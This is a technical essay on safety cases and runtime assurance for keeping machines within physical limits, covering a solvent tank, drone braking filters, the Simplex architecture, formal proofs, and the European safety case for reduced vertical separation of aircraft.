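# Safety cases for systems that hold machines within physical limits: aviation, robotics, industrial control and AI

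## Safety cases and physical limits: the basic ideas

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. Britain requires one for nuclear sites and offshore oil and gas installations, and engineers in aviation, railways and medical devices use the same form of argument.

Aircraft, robots and industrial plants have protective functions whose only purpose is to keep a physical quantity, such as an aircraft's height above the ground or the pressure in a vessel, within a limit. If a pilot, an operator or a computer program commands a movement or a flow that would break the limit, the protective function blocks or corrects the command. The function is usually simple, but the commands may come from any source, including AI software that nobody can check completely.

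### A tank that must not overflow

In a simple example, a pump fills an open storage tank, two metres deep, with solvent through an inlet valve. A program controls when the pump runs and how fast. If the level reaches the rim, solvent spills onto the floor and its vapour may catch fire.

Engineers distinguish hazards from risks. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, defines a hazard in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) as the potential for harm from something's intrinsic properties, and a risk as the chance that someone or something of value suffers that harm in a particular way. For example, a solvent's flammability is a hazard even if the solvent never leaves its tank. The risk might be a one in 100,000 chance each year that a spill ignites and kills the operator. HSE's *ALARP "at a glance"* adds that a risk is meaningful only if it includes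 both a likelihood and an effect.

A physical invariant is a condition on measurable physical quantities that must stay true throughout operation, such as "the level stays below two metres". To protect this invariant, the plant has a float switch 20 centimetres below the rim (the sensor), a relay wired to the switch (the decision) and a spring-loaded inlet valve (the actuator). When the liquid lifts the float, the relay cuts the valve's power and the spring closes it.

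Together these parts form a gate, the function that checks each proposed action against the invariants and passes, changes or refuses it, or takes over control. This gate is crude because it passes every pump command until the water reaches the float, and then passes none. The filling program is the proposing controller. It suggests actions, but the safety argument does not rely on those actions being good. Closing the valve is the fallback, a simple and separately verified action that takes over when the gate refuses. It leaves the tank in a safe state, a condition in which the system can remain without the hazard developing further. A safe state is easy to reach for a tank, but an aircraft in flight cannot just stop, so its fallback has to keep flying it, for instance by pulling up. Aviation uses the term runtime assurance for a monitor, a switch and a fallback placed around a function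 that nobody can fully verify in advance.

A demand is an occasion on which the gate must act to prevent harm. The chance that the gate fails on such an occasion is its probability of failure on demand, which industrial standards grade in four safety integrity levels. Suppose the program would overfill the tank once in ten years if the gate didn't stop it, and the gate fails on one demand in a thousand. Spills then happen about once in 10,000 years. If one spill in ten kills the operator, this gives the one-in-100,000 risk above.

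That multiplication assumes that the program and the gate fail independently. If the program takes its level reading from the same float switch as the gate, one stuck float makes the program overfill the tank and also keeps the valve open. This is a common-cause failure, a single event that disables several supposedly independent protections. Independence is also central to "defence in depth" as the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear regulator, describes it. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, sets out five levels, from conservative design through control, protection and the management of severe accidents to emergency response. The float switch belongs to the third level. ONR also wants designers to aim for an inherently safe design, which eliminates the hazard instead of controlling it. If the supply drum held less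 than the tank's free space, no command could cause an overflow and the tank would need no gate.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case gives other people reason to believe that a safeguard will work, for example that a gate will hold back a solvent. It has three parts. The claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the tank does not overflow". The evidence consists of test records, calculations and inspection reports. The argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim. Without it, a reader must guess why the evidence is enough.

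A claim also needs an operating domain, the stated conditions under which the argument is meant to hold, such as the solvent, the pump and the range of temperatures. If the tank is later filled with a stickier liquid that gums up the float, the old argument no longer applies. For that reason, *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for AI, treats the case as a through-life document, which engineers begin at the start of development and keep up to date afterwards. ONR likewise expects operators to revise the case after modifications, incidents and ageing. It also warns that producing a case does not by itself make an installation safe; someone still has to carry out what the case requires.

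Many authors draw the argument as a diagram in goal structuring notation, which originated at the University of York in the early 1990s. The *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021), from Britain's Safety-Critical Systems Club (SCSC), defines its shapes. A small diagram for the tank has five boxes.

| Box | Shape | Text in the box |
|---|---|---|
| Goal 1 | Rectangle | The tank does not overflow |
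| Context | Box with rounded ends | Two-metre tank; the pump raises the level by at most 1 cm per second |
| Strategy | Parallelogram | Argue that the inflow stops before the level reaches the rim, whatever the filling program commands |
| Goal 2 | Rectangle | The valve closes within 10 seconds of the level reaching the float switch, 20 cm below the rim |
| Solution | Circle | Report of 200 trip tests, all successful |

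Lines with solid arrowheads mean "supported by". They run from goal 1 to the strategy, from the strategy to goal 2, and from goal 2 to the solution, which is the notation's word for a reference to evidence. A line with a hollow arrowhead means "in context of" and joins goal 1 to its context.

The drawing helps a critic see which steps to question. A critic might accept that a level rising at one centimetre per second for ten seconds rises ten centimetres and stops short of the rim, but ask whether a second pipe feeds the tank, or whether the valve will still close after five years of sticky residue. The 200 successful tests also cannot support a failure rate of one in a thousand, because a valve that fails once in every hundred demands would still pass all 200 about 13 per cent of the time. The author can answer with further goals, state an assumption in an oval marked "A", or put a small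 hollow diamond under a goal to show that its support is still missing. SCSC states that the notation documents an argument but does not establish that it is true. ONR's guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, has an appendix on the shortcomings of the safety case for the Nimrod, a British military aircraft.

### Where the practice came from

Safety cases developed through British regulation of dangerous industrial plants. Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may operate a nuclear installation without a licence, and condition 23 of today's standard licence requires an adequate safety case. The same condition requires the operator to identify the limits that safety depends on, so in this industry the physical limits are derived from the safety case.

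The offshore industry adopted safety cases after explosion and fire destroyed Piper Alpha, a large oil production platform in the North Sea, on 6 July 1988, killing 167 people. Until then, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety management changing in U.K. North Sea* (1991), safety had rested on inspectors enforcing rigid regulations that applied equally to all installations. Lord Cullen's public inquiry into the disaster made 106 recommendations. The first, quoted in Thompson and Taylor's *Are Safety Cases past their sell by date?* (2018), was that regulation should require operators to submit a safety case for each installation.

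Parliament responded with the Safety Case Regulations of 1992, which required the operator to demonstrate that its management system was adequate and that it had reduced, or would reduce, the risks of major accidents to the lowest reasonably practicable level. From the end of November 1995 it was unlawful to run an installation in British waters without a safety case that HSE had accepted. HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) estimated that the change cost the industry £1.2 billion to £1.4 billion by the end of that year.

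### Arguing for safety and complying with rules

In regulation by safety case, the operator argues that the system is safe and the regulator judges the argument, whereas in regulation by compliance, the regulator lists rules and the applicant shows that the system meets them. ONR draws a similar contrast between goal-based duties, which set a test of reasonableness and usually leave the method open, and prescriptive duties, which may specify a number or how to reach it.

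Prescriptive rules and safety cases each have a weakness. A rule that every solvent tank must have a cut-off switch 15 centimetres below the rim is easy to inspect, but a tank could comply and still overflow if its pump raised the level by three centimetres per second and the valve took more than five seconds to close. With a safety case, the operator must do that calculation and the regulator must check it. HSE concedes that the flexibility of goal-setting requires both to exercise judgement, and that deciding can be hard.

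Most sectors combine prescriptive rules with safety cases. HSE expects operators to follow recognised good practice where it exists unless they can show that an alternative works at least as well, so good practice functions much like a prescriptive rule. Offshore, more specific regulations on fire and explosion soon joined the safety case, and when researchers interviewed managers at 21 companies for HSE, the most common worry about the new regime was a return to prescription. Safety arguments also appear in sectors that rely mainly on other methods. American approval of medical devices has its own established procedure, but guidance issued in 2010 asked makers of infusion pumps to include a safety case in their submissions. Civil aircraft certification consists largely of listed requirements, but one of them sets tolerable failure probabilities, and the applicant has to argue that the design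 meets them.

### How safe is safe enough

No argument can show that the risk is zero, so the claim needs a threshold. British law defines this threshold in words, requiring risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The test comes from a 1949 Court of Appeal judgment, Edwards v. National Coal Board. The owner may leave out a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it takes are in "gross disproportion" to the risk. In HSE's two extreme examples, spending £1 million to save five employees from bruised knees is grossly disproportionate, but spending it to prevent an explosion that could kill 150 people plainly is not.

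Risks in the middle are harder to judge, as the tank example shows. A second, independent float switch costs £2,000 and cuts the operator's risk of death from one in 100,000 a year to one in a million. Over 30 years, that prevents an expected 0.00027 deaths. If we value a prevented death at £2 million for illustration, the benefit is £540. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reject the switch, but ALARP may still require it. Whether a cost of nearly four times the benefit is a "gross" disproportion is a matter of judgement. HSE gives no formula, only guidance that a larger initial risk justifies a larger disproportion.

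A threshold can also be a number. HSE treats a yearly risk of death above one in 1,000 for a worker, or one in 10,000 for a member of the public, as generally unacceptable. It regards a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. A risk between those limits is tolerable if it is also ALARP, so the numbers set the range within which cost is weighed. For a single industrial accident that kills 50 people or more, HSE's limit is one in 5,000 a year. HSE calls all these figures guidelines, and the upper limits for individuals rarely affect decisions. For example, the death rate among British construction workers in 1999/2000 was about one in 21,000, well below the limit of one in 1,000.

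Both yardsticks are now in dispute. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025*, an independent report for the British government, blamed regulators for costly, over-cautious decisions and called for ministers to define tolerable risk. In *A proportionate approach to health and safety risk*, the law firm Burges Salmon describes a test that it proposed and the review took up. The test replaces gross disproportion with a broader question of what is proportionate. The government promised an expert panel, but at the end of September Wangmo (2026) reported in *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that clarifications of the risk definitions were more than 90 days late.

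Frazin (2026), in *US moves to eliminate longtime radiation safety principle for nuclear power*, reports a more drastic proposal by the American regulator to drop the requirement to keep radiation exposure "as low as is reasonably achievable" and rely on dose limits alone. Supporters rightly say that limits are less subjective. Critics are also right that exposures could then rise to the limit without penalty, because a limit alone gives operators no reason to keep exposures below it.

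### Why a physical limit is easier to argue about

The strategy box for the tank contains the phrase "whatever the filling program commands". Write *s* for the height of the switch, *r* for the fastest rate at which the pump can raise the level, *t* for the time the valve takes to close and *H* for the height of the rim. The tank cannot overflow if

*s* + *r* × *t* < *H*

Here that is 1.8 + 0.01 × 10 = 1.9 metres, which is below 2. An engineer can measure every term with a tape measure and a stopwatch, and can confirm from the wiring that the program cannot hold the valve open. No term describes the program, so the inequality holds for every sequence of commands, including those nobody thought of, and still holds if the program is replaced.

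To reach the same conclusion by analysing the program, somebody would have to show that it never orders an overfill. That is feasible for a few dozen lines of code but harder for an AI system. *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems* (2026) explains that traditional safety cases rely on well-specified boundaries, stable architectures and known failure modes, whereas the behaviour of generative AI varies with its prompts, and fine-tuning or a new deployment changes its risks.

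The easier argument supports a narrower claim. The gate keeps solvent off the floor, but the program can still fill the tank with the wrong solvent. The tank is also a favourable example because its level is a single quantity that a cheap sensor detects directly. "The robot does not hurt anyone" is not a quantity, so engineers have to replace it with limits on speed, distance and force, and then argue separately that a robot which stays within those limits does not cause injury.

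## Turning a physical limit into a rule a machine can check

The float switch in the solvent tank sits 20 centimetres below the rim because the liquid keeps rising while the valve closes. Every gate needs an allowance like this. For the tank the allowance is a fixed distance, but for a moving machine it depends on speed, so the gate has to recalculate it continually.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) illustrates the problem with a car two feet from a wall, travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car still obeys the limit because it has not touched the wall, but it will hit the wall about 14 milliseconds later whatever the driver does. A gate that tested only for contact would have passed every command until the impact.

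Engineers therefore work with two sets of states. A state is the list of quantities, such as position and speed, that determine how the machine can move next. The allowed set contains every state that satisfies the limit now. The safe set contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the machine in the allowed set from then on. The car is in the allowed set but has already left the safe set, which the gate is meant to prevent.

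The size of the safe set depends on the fallback. A car that can swerve as well as brake has a larger safe set than a car that can only brake. The largest safe set that any controller could achieve with the machine's real motors and brakes is called the viability kernel. Designers often use a smaller set because the methods for computing the kernel scale badly to machines with many moving parts.

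### Invariant sets and Nagumo's condition

A set of states is forward invariant if a machine that starts in the set never leaves it. Whether a set is forward invariant depends on both the machine and its controller.

Nobody can check invariance by following every possible path, because there are infinitely many. The Japanese mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed in 1942 that it is enough to look at the edge. Take a smooth function *h* of the state *x* that is positive inside the set, zero on its edge and negative outside. In the form that Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give, the set is invariant if and only if

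d*h*/d*t* ≥ 0 at every state where *h*(*x*) = 0

provided that *h* is not flat at the edge. In words, the motion at the edge must point inwards or run along it. To escape, the machine would have to cross the edge, and *h* would have to fall as it did so.

Consider a drone flying straight at a wall. Write *d* for its distance from the wall, *v* for its speed and *b* for the deceleration its brakes can deliver. The obvious choice is *h* = *d*, which says only that the drone has not reached the wall. At the edge, where *d* = 0, this *h* changes at the rate −*v*, which is negative for any drone still moving forward, so Nagumo's condition fails. Now subtract the braking distance:

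*h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*)

Under full braking, the distance to the wall and the braking distance both shrink at *v* metres per second. So *h* stays constant, the condition holds, and a drone that brakes fully at the edge of this set never leaves it.

### A braking distance with delays and errors

Suppose the drone approaches at 10 m/s, can brake at 5 m/s² and reacts after 0.2 seconds. It covers 10 × 0.2 = 2 metres before the brakes act and another 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 metres while braking. The gate must therefore intervene while at least 12 metres remain.

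That sum assumes the drone holds its speed during the 0.2 seconds. The proposing controller might be accelerating instead, and Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, allow for this. With *A* for the greatest acceleration and *ε* for the longest reaction time, their rule for a stationary obstacle is

*d* > *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1) × (*Aε*²/2 + *εv*)

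If *A* is zero this gives 12 metres again. If the drone can accelerate at 2 m/s², it gives 12.9.

Measurement errors add to the required distance. Suppose the position reading can be wrong by up to 1 metre and the speed reading by up to 0.5 m/s. The drone may then actually be flying at 10.5 m/s, so it covers 2.1 metres while reacting and 11.0 while braking. Adding the metre of position error gives 14.1 metres. The speed error adds slightly more distance than the position error because braking distance grows with the square of speed. The calculation is only as good as the two error bounds, which are harder to justify when an AI system does the measuring, as a later section explains.

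The rule limits the drone's speed at each distance from the wall, so the drone may come closer than 14 metres if it flies slowly enough. At 2 m/s, the same calculation gives a minimum distance of only 2.1 metres.

### Switching to a verified controller

The Simplex architecture is the switching form of runtime assurance. The proposing controller normally drives, and the fallback, usually a controller simple enough for engineers to verify in full, takes over when the monitor finds that waiting any longer would be unsafe. Each control step runs as follows:

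1. The proposing controller suggests a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state that the machine would reach by the next check if it carried out the command.
3. The monitor tests whether the fallback could still succeed from the predicted state.
4. If it could, the switch passes the command. If not, the switch sends the fallback's command to the actuators instead.

Suppose the drone's 0.2 seconds is the time between two checks, its sensors are exact, and its autopilot keeps commanding 10 m/s. At 13 metres from the wall, the monitor predicts that the drone will be 11 metres away at the next check. Braking takes 10 metres, so the monitor passes the command. At 11 metres it predicts 9, which is too few, so the switch orders full braking and the drone stops one metre short of the wall. The monitor passes a command only if the fallback will still work at the next check, so by induction the fallback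 is always available.

One way to carry out the third step is to compute the safe set in advance and store it. This leaves little work for the on-board computer, but the computation becomes intractable for complicated machines. Another is for the monitor to simulate the fallback from the predicted state and check that the path stays within the limit throughout and ends in a safe state, such as a hover for a drone or a holding circle for an aeroplane. Simulation copes better with changing surroundings, but the forecast becomes more sensitive to noise the further ahead it runs.

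A single simulated path also leaves out gusts and other disturbances. Reachability analysis replaces the path with a tube that contains every state the machine could reach under any disturbance within stated bounds. The switch acts as soon as any part of the tube touches a forbidden state. Exact tubes are hard to compute, so engineers use a larger tube known to contain the exact one, which makes the switch act too early rather than too late.

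The fallback itself does not have to be trustworthy. Hobbs and colleagues describe designs in which an unverified program, even a neural network, proposes recovery paths and the monitor checks each one. The machine always keeps the last path that passed and follows it to its safe end if the program fails to find a new one. The safety case then has to justify the monitor and the model inside it, rather than the fallback.

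The switch also needs a rule for handing control back. If it hands control back as soon as the state is safe again, the machine may switch rapidly between the two controllers, which wears out actuators and jolts passengers. A latched design keeps the fallback controller active until a release condition is met, such as a fixed time passing or a human operator assessing the problem.

Simplex is decades old, but engineers are now proposing it for AI. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) would place large general-purpose AI models behind a Simplex-style monitor and a verified controller. They argue that formally verifying the large model directly runs into severe problems of scale and specification.

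### Finding the nearest safe command

Simplex either passes a command or replaces it. A control barrier function filter can also correct a command slightly, and it begins to do so before the machine reaches the edge of the safe set. It extends Nagumo's condition to the whole set:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*α* × *h*(*x*)

The designer chooses *α*, a positive number. (The general theory allows any continuous, strictly increasing function of *h* that is zero at zero in place of *αh*.) At the edge, where *h* is zero, the rule is the same as Nagumo's condition. Further inside, the margin *h* may shrink no faster than *α* times its current value. If *α* is one per second, a margin of 10 metres may shrink by up to 10 metres per second, and a margin of one metre by up to one metre per second.

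At each step, the filter looks for the command that satisfies this inequality and differs least from the proposed one. Suppose the state changes at the rate *f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*, where *f* describes how the machine moves by itself and *g* how a command *u* alters that motion. Let *p* be the proposed command and *U* the set of commands that the actuators can deliver. The filter then solves this problem:

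choose *u* in *U* to minimise ‖*u* − *p*‖²

subject to ∇*h*(*x*) · (*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*α* × *h*(*x*)

*Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) states the filter in this form. The left side of the constraint is d*h*/d*t* written out. Because the quantity to minimise is a square and the constraint is linear in *u*, this is a quadratic program, which computers can solve quickly and reliably. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) used such a program to resolve conflicts between safety and performance.

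For the drone, with *h* = *d* − *v*²/(2*b*) and *u* as its acceleration towards the wall, the constraint works out as

*u* ≤ *b* × (*αh*/*v* − 1)

The table applies this to a drone flying at 10 m/s whose autopilot is set to hold that speed. It uses *α* = 1 per second and leaves out the reaction time.

| Distance to wall | Margin *h* | Greatest acceleration the filter permits | Effect on the command |
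|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | +5 m/s² | None |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 | None, but any acceleration would be cut |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² | Brakes at half strength |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² | Brakes at full strength |

A larger *α* delays the intervention and makes it more abrupt. With *α* = 5 per second, the filter does not intervene until 12 metres. Hobbs and colleagues compared both designs in a similar simulation, where the proposing controller accelerated at full power towards an obstacle. Simplex jumped from full acceleration to full deceleration, whereas the barrier filter reduced thrust gradually and stayed slightly further from the edge.

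The filter needs no information about where the proposed command came from. The Robotarium, a laboratory where outside users run their own programs on a swarm of small robots, relies on this. Checking every user's code in advance would be too slow, so the laboratory treats the code as a black box and uses barrier filters to stop the robots colliding. Engineers have also flown barrier functions on the X-62A, a modified F-16 fighter described in a later section.

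The barrier has to depend on something that the command changes immediately. Choosing *h* = *d* also fails here, because the rate of change of distance is the speed, and a command to the motors changes the speed only over time. The command *u* therefore does not appear in the inequality, so even unlimited braking power would not help. Designers can include speed in *h*, as above, or use an exponential control barrier function, which places a similar condition on how quickly the rate of change of *h* itself changes. Ames and colleagues use the exponential version to make a simulated two-legged robot place its feet on stepping stones.

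### Proving the rule and its implementation

The drone in the argument above moves continuously, but its computer makes decisions at intervals. Engineers call a system that combines the two a hybrid system, and it is easy to make mistakes in hand-written proofs about one. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Platzer, 2019) describes a logic for writing these proofs and a program, KeYmaera X, that checks every step. Fewer than 2,000 lines of KeYmaera X's code have to be correct for its proofs to be sound, although it normally also relies on separate software for arithmetic.

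A typical theorem states that if the machine starts in a suitable state, the limit holds after any number of rounds of control and motion. The proof uses an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, stays true after each round and implies that the limit holds. Mitsch and colleagues proved their braking rule with an earlier version of the same tool, using the invariant that the robot's distance from every obstacle exceeds *v*²/(2*b*).

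The model deliberately leaves the robot controller's choices open. In each round the robot may brake, stay where it is if it has stopped, or, if the distance test passes, accelerate along any curve within its steering limits. The theorem therefore covers every planner that obeys the test, just as the tank's inequality covered every filling program. The braking strength and reaction time are also left as symbols, so one proof covers all their values.

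The guarantee depends on the definition of "safe". The proof rules out every collision with stationary obstacles. For moving obstacles, it shows only that the robot will have stopped before any contact, provided their top speed is known. If something could come towards the drone at 2 m/s, the 12-metre distance would grow to 16.4 metres. A stronger theorem also guarantees that the robot leaves the obstacle enough room to brake, but it requires assumptions about the obstacle's brakes and reaction time.

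All of these theorems are about models. Platzer illustrates this with a bouncing ball, which he proves will never rise above its starting height. Renaming the file "car" and rerunning the proof would not make any car safer. The proof doesn't describe a real ball either, because the model assumes that the ball loses no energy when it bounces.

ModelPlex, a method within KeYmaera X, addresses this gap. It derives checks for the running machine from a model that engineers have already proved safe, and it proves that the checks are correct. One check compares each command with what the model permits, and another compares the machine's observed motion with what the model predicts. A real bouncing ball, for example, correctly fails these checks. If a check fails, the fallback takes over. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) cites the central theorem, which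 guarantees that the resulting formula preserves safety, and covers systems whose sensors give only partial information about the state.

The checks use exact real numbers, which computers can only approximate. A tool called VeriPhy addresses this gap by translating the checks into machine code through a chain of proofs, so that the program running on the machine meets the theorem's requirements.

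The engineers still have to justify the proof's assumptions that the machine starts in the safe set, that its brakes deliver at least *b*, that a control cycle never takes longer than *ε*, and that sensor errors stay within their bounds. Checking the motion as it happens doesn't always help. If the drone's brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of 5, ModelPlex can detect the shortfall as soon as braking begins, but the fallback is already braking as hard as it can, so a drone that followed the 12-metre rule would hit the wall at about 4.5 m/s.

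### Where the mathematics breaks

The safety case therefore mainly has to justify the assumptions behind the inequalities and proofs. *Bridging the Gap* (Rowanhill, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) sets out the evidence that would support a barrier filter around a neural network under American military airworthiness criteria. First, the limit itself needs a written specification, a peer review and a sign-off by the responsible authority, because a proof about the wrong limit doesn't show that the machine is safe. The derivation of the barrier function also needs expert review. Most of the other evidence concerns whether the model fits the machine.

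The most common weakness is a wrong model of how the machine moves. Altunkaya and Özkol (2025), in *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions*, tested a barrier filter on a simulated F-16, and it avoided the ground in 849 of 850 random dives. The theorem behind the filter guarantees avoidance whenever its assumptions hold, so at least one assumption must have been false in the remaining dive. The result is good, but even if the dives were typical of real ones, it would be consistent with a failure rate as high as one in 180.

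To defend the model, the safety case needs measurements of the real machine at its heaviest and in the worst permitted weather, a comparison with a more detailed simulation, and evidence that the simulation is valid. It also needs a table of the largest disturbances, with reasons for each figure. Designers can then require the barrier inequality to hold for every disturbance in the table. Otherwise, disturbances may push the machine out of the original set. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which the machine still stays within a larger, relaxed version of that set. The safety case must then show that the larger set also lies inside the physical limit.

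Delay is easier to measure but just as easy to underestimate. At 10 m/s, the drone travels another metre for every extra tenth of a second. The safety case therefore needs the longest delay between the sensor reading and the brakes taking effect, rather than the average. The evidence consists of documented update rates and delays, worst-case timings on the actual computer under full load, and an account of what the gate does if a calculation finishes late. A monitor that simulates the fallback has a related problem, because it checks the path only at separate instants and the machine might cross the limit between two of them. The designer has to use short enough time steps or add a margin, and the safety case should justify the choice.

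The quadratic program can have no solution when the safety constraint requires more than the actuators can deliver. For machines whose equations are linear, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) provides certificates that a solution will continue to exist. Ames and colleagues describe a more general remedy. The designer picks an evasive manoeuvre that the machine can perform and defines *h* as the smallest clearance along the manoeuvre's path. Under mild conditions, that manoeuvre then always satisfies the inequality inside the safe set.

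The safety case should therefore prove that every state in the safe set has at least one available command that satisfies the constraint. It should also include measurements of the actuators at their weakest, for instance with a nearly flat battery. If the drone's brakes might deliver only 80 per cent of nominal strength, the 14.1 metres increase to 16.9.

A system may be able to stay within either of two limits but not both at once. For example, the only climb that keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground might take it out of its permitted airspace. One solution is a single gate that looks for a manoeuvre that satisfies both limits. Hobbs and colleagues report that this gives better manoeuvres but greatly increases cost and development time. The alternative is to keep separate gates and rank them, so that the aircraft avoids the ground first and returns to its airspace afterwards. Rowanhill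 and colleagues require a mathematical analysis showing that the filter can satisfy all its barrier functions together. Where no analysis can show this, the safety case has to include the ranking and an argument that breaking the lower-ranked limit is tolerable.

Finally, there may be no safe fallback. An aeroplane's holding circle, for example, is safe only while the fuel lasts and nothing else enters it. A machine may already be outside its safe set when the gate starts up, or a gust may push it out. Even a barrier filter, which in theory needs no separate fallback, should have one for when its program finds no solution. The safety case must show that the fallback ends in a safe state and, if that state is temporary, how long it lasts. The case also needs tests that trigger the fallback from the edge of the safe set, where it has the least room, and a check at start-up that the machine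 is inside the set.

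## How aviation shows that a protective function can be trusted

Aviation justifies its physical limits in two ways. A change to the airspace, such as flying aircraft closer together, needs a safety case much like an offshore operator's. An aircraft must be certified, and the certification requirement on system failures calls for a similar argument.

### A safety case for flying 1,000 feet apart

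Altimeters work by air pressure and lose accuracy in thin air, so European controllers used to keep aircraft above 29,000 feet at least 2,000 feet apart vertically. On 24 January 2002 they halved that minimum for aircraft flying between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, a change known as reduced vertical separation minima (RVSM). Before the change, Kelly reported in FlightGlobal that it would create six new cruising levels and was expected to raise capacity by 20 per cent in some sectors. The decision to go ahead depended on a safety case that EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, had to produce.

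The physical invariant is that aircraft stay 1,000 feet apart when one passes over another. Altimeters, autopilots, pilots and controllers maintain this separation together, with no single gate enforcing it. Any of them can err, so the safety case has to rely on statistics.

*The EUR RVSM Safety Monitoring Report 2004* (Izquierdo, 2004) gives two numerical targets from the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation. Losses of vertical separation may cause at most five fatal accidents per billion flight hours, and technical errors, those of altimeters and height-keeping equipment, may account for at most half of that. Reducing vertical separation must also not increase the overall risk of mid-air collision, so meeting the numerical targets is not enough. ICAO's *AFI RVSM PISC Core Document* (2008) likewise requires a hazard assessment and national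 safety plans for RVSM in Africa.

Altimeter errors are hard to notice in flight because the autopilot holds the height the faulty altimeter shows, and the transponder sends the same reading to the controller, whose screen shows the aircraft at its assigned level. EUROCONTROL therefore measured true heights independently. FlightGlobal reported that the agency used three fixed monitoring stations, in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, and 25 portable satellite-positioning units. By 2004, 100 of the 107 classes of aircraft met the height-keeping requirements.

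EUROCONTROL then calculated the technical risk in three steps:

1. It estimated how often one aircraft passes directly over another at the next level. Direct passes are too rare to count, so analysts counted passes within half a nautical mile and scaled the number down to the width of an aircraft. The answer was 0.00809 per flight hour, or about once in 124 hours.
2. It estimated the chance that two aircraft supposedly 1,000 feet apart are actually at the same height. For this, analysts combined the measured altimeter errors with the measured deviations from the assigned level. The answer was 3.62 in a billion.
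3. It multiplied the two figures, which gives 0.029 fatal accidents per billion flight hours, about 85 times below the technical target.

The second step is the weakest because it concerns errors much larger than those that aircraft normally make. Ordinary deviations from the assigned level had a standard deviation of about 40 feet. EUROCONTROL fitted a double exponential curve to these deviations, under which about one reading in 250,000 is off by more than 350 feet, compared with fewer than one in a hundred million billion under a bell curve with the same spread. The choice of curve matters far more than the precision of the average. Izquierdo attributes a fourfold fall in the estimate since 2003 to more data on the rare large errors. The calculation also assumes that altimeter errors do not grow as aircraft age.

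In the training slides *EUR RVSM*, Fowler (2008) calls the case one of the best examples in air traffic management. Fowler distinguishes direct evidence, such as a collision-risk figure, from backing evidence that the figure can be trusted, such as the quality of the tools and the competence of the people who used them.

### What the monitoring found

Technical errors in the carefully measured equipment accounted for less than 4 per cent of the estimated total risk. Between January and May 2004, EUROCONTROL collected 51 reports of aircraft leaving their assigned height and used 29 of them. Sixteen of the 29 involved mistakes by pilots or misunderstandings between pilots and controllers, and nine involved deviations of 1,000 feet or more. Adding these operational errors raised the estimate to between 0.81 and 1.97 fatal accidents per billion hours, which was still below the target of five.

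The other 96 per cent or more depended on people reporting their own mistakes. The reporting rate had fallen by more than half since the previous estimate and, as Izquierdo acknowledges, fewer reports lower the calculated risk whether or not people make fewer mistakes. The report calls the operation "tolerably safe" but concludes that the operational data cannot establish with adequate confidence that the overall target is met. SKYbrary's *Operational Error in European RVSM Airspace* (2022) reproduces a 2008 EUROCONTROL alert that warned that operational errors had continued to increase and had raised the estimated collision risk.

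Accident data would not settle the question quickly either. Ladkin's *The RVSM Pre-Implementation Safety Case* assumes eight million two-hour flights a year and estimates that 10 to 20 years of data would give reasonable confidence. That estimate is optimistic, because Europe would need about 600 million flight hours without a collision, or 37 years at the assumed traffic level, to show with 95 per cent confidence that the collision rate is below one in 200 million hours.

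Regional agencies still repeat the calculation. The Australian Airspace Monitoring Agency's *RVSM vertical safety assessment* (2026) describes how a panel of specialists reads each report of a large deviation and records how many minutes the aircraft spent at a wrong level, or how many levels it crossed. Analysts multiply these counts by the risk of each minute or crossing to get the operational risk, then add the technical risk. For 2024 the total was 0.92 fatal accidents per billion flight hours. Six failures of coordination between control centres contributed almost a third of the operational risk. The *RVSM Safety Monitoring Report (SMR) 2025* (2026) from MIDRMA, the Middle East's monitoring agency, also puts both kinds of risk well below target.

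Researchers have considered halving the vertical gap between aircraft again, to 500 feet. *Collision Risk in extended 500 ft RVSM Airspace with geometric altimetry* (Boshuizen, Klein Obbink and colleagues, 2025) calculates that this is possible in theory if aircraft measure height by satellite instead of air pressure. The technical risk would meet the target by a small margin. Jamming and false satellite signals remain unsolved problems, and they could mislead many aircraft at once.

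### When a safeguard adds risk

The European safety case deliberately left out the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS). Most airliners carry this system, which tells the pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. EUROCONTROL reasoned that ACAS can only reduce risk, so a calculation without it errs on the safe side.

Ladkin (2002) argues in *Technical Note RVS-RR-02-03* that this step is invalid. It would work if ACAS never increased risk, but ACAS probably did so on 1 July 2002, when two aircraft collided near Lake Constance and 71 people died. One crew followed an ACAS instruction to descend. The other received an ACAS instruction to climb but followed a controller's instruction to descend. Without ACAS, the first aircraft would probably have stayed level and the other would have passed below it.

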